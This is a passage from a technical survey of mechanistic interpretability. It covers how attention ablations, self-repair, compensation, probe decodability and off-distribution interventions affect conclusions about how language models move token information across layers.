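Llama 3 8B still solved the sums when Mamidanna and colleagues did this after the first 15 layers, but not after 16. They then restricted attention in the rest of the network too. The last position could attend to the whole prompt only in the 16th and 17th layers, and after that only to itself and the first token. From the 16th layer on, all other positions could attend only to themselves and the first token. This reduced model gave the right answer on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the full model solved.

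Two layers of attention are thus enough to carry the operands to the last position, and they end at the layer where Yan's table puts the boundary. When Mamidanna and colleagues removed the 59 least important of the 64 heads in these layers, accuracy was still 95.5 percent. Three of the five remaining heads attended mainly to the first, second and third operands respectively.

They also tested whether the unrestricted model needs these layers. Blocking the last position's attention to everything but the first token in the 16th layer alone caused a large drop on every arithmetic task they tried. Doing so in the 17th layer affected all but two of the tasks.

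Simpler ways of delaying the transfer failed. The reduced model solved none of the sums when, in the early layers, each token attended only to itself and the first token. It also solved none when the researchers copied the embeddings forward, averaged over random tokens, or ran each token in its own prompt. The averaged states did work, which indicates that the early layers supply something more general than the operands, such as the information that the prompt is a sum. A researcher who had only blocked attention in the first 15 layers would have concluded instead that the operands must reach other positions early.

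The result shows what is sufficient, not what normally happens. The intact model may well move operands between positions earlier, and averaging would remove the moved information. The result also applies only to single-token numbers. In a word split into several tokens, averaging would erase what the last token had received from the earlier ones. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 needs about three more layers to collect this information for three-token words than for two-token words, but less than one more layer for each further token.

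The reduced model's accuracy also depends on how the problem is worded. It solved every "The sum of A and B is" prompt that the full model solved, but only 0.5 percent of addition problems about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.1 percent of sums written as Python code. The full model solved nearly all of both. These tests do not show whether the averaging or the two-layer limit caused the failures. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J worked only with a shorter delay. With nine layers of waiting and then seven or eight layers of transfer, they solved 62 and 65 percent of the additions that the full models solved.

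### The earlier two-phase account

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) had already proposed in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* that language models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it mostly within the current position. They interfered with the states of all earlier tokens from a chosen layer on and checked the answers. In one test they replaced these states with random vectors of the same length, and in another they froze them so that later layers kept reading the old versions. They also skipped attention altogether, which is cumulative ablation.

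| Operation | Capitals of countries (three models) | One-digit sums and subtractions (Llemma 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze earlier tokens' states | Harmless in about the top half of the layers | Harmless in about the top half |
| Replace them with random vectors | Harmless in about the top 30% | Harmless only in about the top 10% |
| Skip attention | Similar to random vectors | Chance level wherever it begins |

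Replacing the states with random vectors is the most informative test for token identity because it removes everything the states held about their tokens. No probe could then read "Italy" from its own position, yet the models still answered "Rome" if the replacement happened late enough. In a related test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" after early replacements, but replacements in the top third of the layers had no effect.

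The arithmetic results seem to contradict those from Llama 3. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model keeps using attention to the end because every token in a sum is critical. But they also found that in the last few layers, Llemma gave its usual answers even when the earlier tokens' states were random, so it can hardly have needed new information from them. Skipping attention must have removed something else, perhaps a constant part of the output or the position's attention to itself.

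The boundary also varied between models and tasks. When the answer was a passage from a given text, Llama 2 tolerated frozen states from about layer 20 and Yi-6B from about layer 25. Mistral 7B matched its normal performance only when freezing began at layer 30 or later, out of 32.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B by a different method. They skipped one whole layer at earlier positions and measured how much the computation at later positions changed. On ten maths word problems, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed that computation, apart from a few layers near the top. But late layers were about as important as early ones for the prediction at their own position.

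In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues also replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state. In an arithmetic example, doing this at any layer up to the middle of the network disturbed the answer about equally for all tokens, but it had little effect after that. By then, the information needed from each token had evidently reached the later positions.

### Tasks that need attention until late

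The layer at which a model stops needing attention also depends on which part of the input it attends to. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave models five example translations and a new sentence to translate between English and French. They masked all attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onward. Llama 7B stopped needing this attention somewhere between layers 13 and 18 of 32, earlier when translating into English than into French. GPT-Neo stopped needing it only around layer 25.

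When Sia and colleagues also masked the sentence to be translated, GPT-Neo and Llama never reached their normal translation quality, no matter how late in the network the masking began. Evidently, the models can encode the task by the middle layers, but they still have to attend to the source sentence for each word they produce, partly in layers near the top.

Tests that remove attention from only some layers show similar differences. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies a Falcon model that combines attention with a recurrent component. Removing attention from the last third of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 0.568 to 0.553. Removing it from the middle third reduced the score on school maths problems to zero. The recurrent components can also move information between positions, so the last third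 may still have moved some without attention.

Copying a name is the clearest exception to the two-phase account. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* tests Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, on prompts that state a person's name and then ask for it. The researchers removed attention to the name in eight neighbouring layers at a time. This caused few or no failures in the first half of the network but many in the second half, mostly in one group of layers just past the middle and another at the very end. Removing attention around layer 24 did much less damage.

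They also ran the opposite test, in which the last position could read the name only within a single window of layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network, but often did when it was in the second half. Windows of 12 layers worked best near the end of the network. They left out prompts that already failed when the other tokens could not attend to the name.

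The difference from arithmetic makes sense because a sum takes further computation after the operands arrive, while a copied name needs almost none, so the model can read the name very late. Attention in the early layers still matters, but at other positions. As described earlier, copying often failed when the surrounding tokens could not attend to the name. Restoring that attention in just layers 5 and 6 substantially improved exact copying in both of the templates with the worst failures.

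These surrounding tokens generally do not contain the name themselves. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name, almost all of the model's answers were wrong. A description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" helped somewhat, while a wrong profession or "a human" did not. The context mostly seems to help the late layers find the name instead of supplying a second copy of it.

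### Early layers that only re-encode tokens

Removing attention from the earliest layers can ruin a task even when the task doesn't require early transfer between tokens. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found such a case in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They studied hybrid models in which most layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, and some use ordinary softmax attention. The prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and a question about one of them.

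Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, and every fourth one uses softmax attention. The first three layers use linear attention, and setting their linear-attention outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01. But accuracy returned to 1.00 when Zeng and colleagues replaced this three-layer block with a fitted linear map that treats each token separately and so cannot move information between positions. For this task, the block therefore only needs to convert each token's identity into a form that later layers can use.

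The block does more in ordinary text, where replacing it with the linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.6 to 44.7. Some of that increase may come from missing information about neighbouring tokens, but the linear map also leaves out the block's non-linear processing.

Transfer between positions matters more just before the model looks up the answer. When the researchers cut off the network at different depths, it did no better than chance at picking among the eight values until they included the softmax layer at depth 20. The three linear-attention layers before it determine which pair this layer looks up. When the researchers replaced those three layers' output at the last position with their output from a prompt containing a different question, the model answered that other question in 99 percent of cases.

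Copying the fixed-size state that these linear-attention layers had built up from the earlier tokens worked equally well. Replacing only the layers' input at the last position had no effect. The linear-attention state therefore carries the identity of the requested word to the last position, where the softmax layer uses it to find the matching value. Cumulatively ablating only softmax attention would leave this transfer in place, so a test in a hybrid model has to remove both kinds of attention.

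### How the depth depends on the measure

The depth at which attention stops being needed also depends on how an unharmed prediction is defined. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) removed either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from a chosen layer onward in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. They recorded the new rank of the intact model's most likely token and the change in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The table gives part of the results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when".

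| First layer affected | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 21 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of the next token depends more directly on the MLPs than on attention. For this prompt, the original top token's rank supports their conclusion only when removal starts in the early layers. When it started at layer 13 or 17, removing attention displaced that token further than removing the MLPs did. The entropies support the conclusion at every starting layer in the table except the first. Judged by the top token, attention is needed until somewhere between layers 17 and 21, but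 judged by entropy it might be dispensable from layer 2.

In a more extreme case, from a second prompt, the researchers removed attention at every position except the last and examined the prediction after the word "symbolic". The scores of the two most likely next tokens normally differed by 0.126. With attention removed from the first layer, they still differed by 0.118, but the entropy rose from 4.66 to 8.50, so the prediction had become far more diffuse. The published results cover only two prompts, but they show that a single measure can fail to reveal severe damage.

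An ablation can also disrupt the lookup without lowering accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three linear-attention layers before the lookup, Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers recovered the answer. But in the softmax layer that does the lookup, attention to the requested pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the score difference in favour of the right value fell from 23.8 to 11.6.

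Results about token identity depend on whether the measure requires the exact token. When the surrounding words could not attend to the name, Qwen3-8B gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". A measure that accepts any correct reference would count these answers as successes. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* reports both measures, and only the exact-token measure detects the loss of the original token.

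A model can also answer correctly when the tokens behind the answer are no longer decodable. In Yan's experiment, once the model can do without attention, the last position must hold enough information to produce the sum, but it need not hold the operands. Since 422 ordered pairs of positive whole numbers add up to 423, a state that encoded only that sum would always give the right answer but leave 8.7 bits of uncertainty about which pair was in the prompt.

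Cumulative ablation could measure token information directly if the researcher tested whether a probe could recover one operand, rather than whether the model's answer was correct. The probe would read the last position near the end of the network, and the researcher would refit it for each layer at which ablation starts. If the probe recovered the operand with attention removed from layer 18 on, the operand's identity must have reached the last position by layer 17. If the probe failed while the answer stayed correct, the model might have kept only the sum, or kept the operand in a form the probe could not read.

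## When other components hide the effect of an ablation

An ablation is easiest to interpret if the rest of the model stays the same. But later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing one output changes later ones, and those changes can offset the ablation's effect.

### Heads that cancel an earlier head

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. They followed each component's output through the later layers with the projection ratio:

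$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the vector being inspected, such as the residual stream at a later layer. A ratio of 1 means $b$ is fully present in $a$, and 0 means $a$ is orthogonal to $b$. A negative ratio means $a$ points partly in the opposite direction to $b$.

Suppose the residual stream holds $(1,-2)$ and a head adds $b = (2,1)$. The stream becomes $(3,-1)$, and the ratio is $(6-1)/5 = 1$. Later heads add $(-1.8,-0.9)$, which has a ratio of $-0.9$. This leaves the stream at $(1.2,-1.9)$, with a ratio of 0.1.

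One head in the first layer of GELU-4L followed this pattern. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for its output stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell almost to 0 at the third layer's attention module. Six of the eight heads in that module wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head. Their combined output had a median ratio of $-0.907$, so they typically cancelled 90.7 percent of what that head had written. In a quarter of cases the ratio was below $-1.128$, so they subtracted more than it had added.

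The six heads might write in that direction regardless of what the first head does. To check, Janiak and colleagues removed the first head's output only from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the six heads read the first head's output and write back its negative. The ratio still declined in later layers, so other components probably help remove the signal.

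Suppose a researcher ablates the first head in the vector example. The stream stays at $(1,-2)$. The later heads have nothing to cancel, so they add nothing, and the final state is $(1,-2)$ instead of $(1.2,-1.9)$. The head wrote a vector of length 2.24, but ablating it moves the later state by only 0.22. A probe at that depth would barely detect the difference, even if the layers in between had used the signal. Probing both before and after the cancellation would reveal the loss.

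Ablating the cancelling heads would instead leave the signal in the residual stream. If heads like these cause the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues saw in Llama, ablating them should make the erased tokens readable again.

However, the GELU-4L study is weaker evidence about token identity. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head's output appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text instead, its output favoured "bottom" just as much. Much of its output may be the same for every text, in which case the later heads mostly remove a constant. The study also covers only one head in one small model.

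### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components change in a way that offsets an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text. They looked at the correct next token's logit, which is its score before the softmax. A head's direct effect is the part of this logit that comes straight from the head's output, without passing through later components. They then used resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, and computed

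$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. The repair was usually partial, and its size varied widely, even for the same head. It could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation can still separate important components from unimportant ones in most cases, because components differ so widely in importance. The measured size of an effect is less reliable, and ablation may misclassify components of borderline importance.

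Some of the repair requires no response from any later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

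With a logit of 10, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because it covers only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and because they capped each token's share between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from dominating the average. It also does not apply to probes, which usually read the hidden state before the final normalisation. But every attention module and MLP normalises its own input, so removing one output can still amplify what later modules receive.

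Freezing the normalisation, by reusing the divisors from the normal run, removes this source of repair, but heads and MLPs can still respond to the ablation. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and such a neuron subtracts $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama 7B, the most effective neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most effective on more than 16 percent of tokens, so a researcher could not prevent the repair by ablating a small fixed group.

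### How far repair distorts the result

In small models, self-repair can hide an ablation's effect completely. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Certain heads fetch the right name and raise this score, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. After ablating name-fetching heads, the loss in the score is

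$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. $R$ is how much less the suppression heads subtract after the ablation, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

When the ablation removed a direct contribution of 0.5 from the score, other components in Pythia-410M added back about 0.55, so the score ended slightly above normal. In Pythia-12B, 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing at the output. One reason is that the suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the score in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so in the larger model they can make up less of the loss by subtracting less.

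A remedy is to hold the responding heads at their normal outputs during the ablation. Gupta and colleagues did this on 2,000 new prompts:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss with all other components free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

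An ordinary ablation in Pythia-410M would suggest that the name-fetching heads are useless or slightly harmful. When both groups of responders are held at their normal output, the loss is close to the direct contribution. In Pythia-12B, the loss exceeds the direct contribution, which shows a limit of the method. Holding a head at its normal output also affects everything downstream of it and may itself do some damage.

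Blocking one specific path avoids some of these side effects, as in the test on GELU-4L, but it may miss the response being studied. Gupta and colleagues removed the name-fetching heads' output only from the input of selected backup heads. These then contributed no more than usual, although they had contributed more after the full ablation. The backup heads evidently respond at least partly to changes that reach them by other paths.

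The word "repair" suggests that a component reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is a side effect of opposition that exists in every normal run. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations step by step, from the normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the verdict:

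$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The contributions followed roughly straight lines. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which means they counteract the main neurons, but less as the signal weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than the earlier 30 percent. The two figures may be compatible, because replacing an output with its value for the opposite statement need not shorten the hidden state the way removing the output does. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence, because they studied one task and selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

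### Compensation and redundancy

An ablation can also do little because another component was already supplying the same information. This is redundancy, and no other component has to change for it to hide the effect. In compensation, another component's output does change, either because it contributes more or because it opposes less. Take two components, A and B, that contribute to a score, with these invented numbers:

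| | A and B normally | Normal score | A removed | A removed, B held at its normal output | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B takes over | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B stops opposing | 1 and −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

If A and B are redundant, removing A halves the score, but the remaining half may be enough for a correct answer. Holding B fixed makes no difference, because B did not change when A was removed. If B compensates, either by substituting for A or by no longer opposing it, holding B fixed makes the drop in score larger. Removing both components exposes a redundant or substitute component but can't show which of the two it is. If B only stops opposing A, removing B as well changes nothing. The heads of the astronomy model AION-1 look redundant, because a probe could read a galaxy's extent from the other heads in an undisturbed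 run.

Compensation and redundancy can occur together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same name task in the smallest GPT-2, where three heads are mainly responsible for fetching the name. Removing all three lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the score by another 0.57, so their response was real compensation. But they were already contributing before the ablation, so they were partly redundant too. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

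Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head that does nothing in a normal run can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart. They therefore ablate each candidate head with the main heads present and again with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablations and 0.5 for chance. Freezing the normalisation raised the score to 0.983, so rescaling did not cause the result.

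To use this method, a researcher must already know the main heads. The method also worked less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between a head's growth and how much of the repair it carried averaged only 0.12. For split words, the equivalent experiment would first remove the heads that bring "po" to the position of "or", then ablate each remaining head and measure how much more this lowers a probe's accuracy than it did before the removal.

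Like the combined test, joint ablation may also cause general damage because the disturbance is larger. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, using image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers. Replacing all modules of one type with their average outputs reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the reductions from the separate ablations.

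For comparison, they shuffled the entries of the vector that each ablation adds to the hidden state. If the ablation adds $(3,-1,0)$, the shuffled version might add $(0,3,-1)$, which has the same length but no longer matches what the module computed. When they applied the shuffled vectors for all modules at once, the damage compounded far less than with the real ablations, so most of the extra damage from combining ablations depended on the modules' content. For two neighbouring modules, though, shuffled vectors that kept their alignment with each other reproduced most of the extra damage. So if ablating two modules together does more harm than ablating them separately, that doesn't prove that either backs up the other.

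### Information that a probe finds but the output does not depend on

Even a correct probe result may be weak evidence of how the model reaches its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black squares and rectangles in images containing one to ten of them. The model has a hidden state for each image patch and produces its answer from a separate summary token. After training, it counted the shapes correctly in every image.

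In one test, Huang and Chang used two images, the first with a square and a rectangle and the second with only the square. They copied the square's hidden state from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square is the same in both images, so a state that described only the square would not have changed the answer. In the last layers, copying the state had no effect.

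Linear probes for the total count gave the opposite pattern.

| Hidden state | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Weakly decodable, but copying it changes the answer | Over 90% decodable, but copying it has no effect |
| Summary token | Over 90% decodable, but copying it has no effect | Over 90% decodable, and copying it changes the answer |

The two cases without an effect probably have different causes. After the last attention module, nothing in an object patch can reach the summary token, so the patch cannot influence the answer. In the middle layers, later attention modules can still write the count into the summary token, as Huang and Chang suggest, and override the copied state. The lack of an effect would then resemble the self-healing that Ferry and colleagues described, and would not prove that the count at the summary token is useless. Blocking the summary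 token's attention to the patches after copying its state would help distinguish these possibilities.

The weakly decodable object patches do not seem to hold an exact count. When the researchers copied a rectangle's state from an image with four objects into an image with only the rectangle, the model's answer rose to 2 at most. They tested 20 pairs of images in one model, so it is still unclear how common such mismatches are in language models.

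If a probe recovers "po" at the position of "or" after an ablation, researchers should therefore also test behaviour, such as whether the model still continues the text as it would after "poor". Even then, the model can produce the right continuation through another route without using the recovered information. Copying the recovered state into a normal run on "error" would test more directly whether the model uses that information.

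### States that ordinary text never produces

An ablation can push hidden states outside the range that real inputs produce, and later layers may then respond in ways that don't occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) reports such departures with three common kinds of intervention. Even combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. If all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both possible, but taking the first number from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is too far from the origin to be natural.

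Some departures are harmless because they lie in directions that don't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, inputs of class A produce the states $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. One neuron computes $\max(0,\, x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$, which is zero for all four states. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. The first B state becomes $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, and the neuron now outputs 0.5. The neurons that usually signal A stay at zero, so this output alone makes the network answer A.

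The intervention gives the expected answer by a route that no natural input uses. The same could happen in an erasure experiment. If an unusual state activates a normally silent neuron that happens to write token information in a readable form, a refit probe would detect a recovery, but this would not be evidence of how the model normally processes tokens.

The effect of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 removes the difference. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, 3 is at $+1$, 2 is at 0 and 1 is at $-1$. Setting the neuron to zero puts it at $-2$, so zero ablation signals "false" more strongly than a false statement does. If the two activations were 2.2 and 1.8, zero would be at $-10$. The mean over many statements is close to neutral on average, but not for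 every pair, and the position of a resampled value depends on the text it comes from.

Resampled values have the advantage that the component really produces them, but they also carry information about the wrong text. If the output for "err" replaces the output for "po", later layers receive evidence for "err", not just a lack of evidence for "po". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls such misleading evidence spoofing and proposes the constant that leaves the model with the lowest average loss:

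$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{loss when the component always outputs } a\,\big]$$

If zero, mean or resample ablation causes more loss than ablation with the best constant, the excess comes entirely from spoofing. The best constant reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because any value may carry information to later layers. This constant is optimal for the model's predictions, so a probe for token identity might need a different one.

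Comparing an ablation with its shuffled version helps estimate how much damage comes from disturbance alone. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier with ordinary attention, Kousar and Zia found that ablating a module lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled disturbance did. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference was at most about 0.04 points. Single ablations in that model mostly measured how sensitive each place in the network is to any disturbance, though they lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. Shuffling can produce unusual states, since it may move large values into entries that are normally small, but a second control that only flipped the signs of some entries gave similar results.

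In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that an altered state's distance from the nearest natural state hardly helped to show whether an intervention had worked through a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, the distance measure's score for identifying those that used a planted pathway never exceeded 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On a pronoun task, it was 0.21 to 0.46, which means that the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

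A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying misleading successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

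In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent for one method, which searches for directions that change the answer while avoiding those the model mainly uses. These figures come from patching and similar edits. Removing attention from many layers at once may well take the hidden states further from normal, and nobody appears to have applied the clamping test to that kind of ablation. If a probe's recovery disappeared when later neurons were clamped to their usual ranges, the recovery would probably be an artifact of the ablation.
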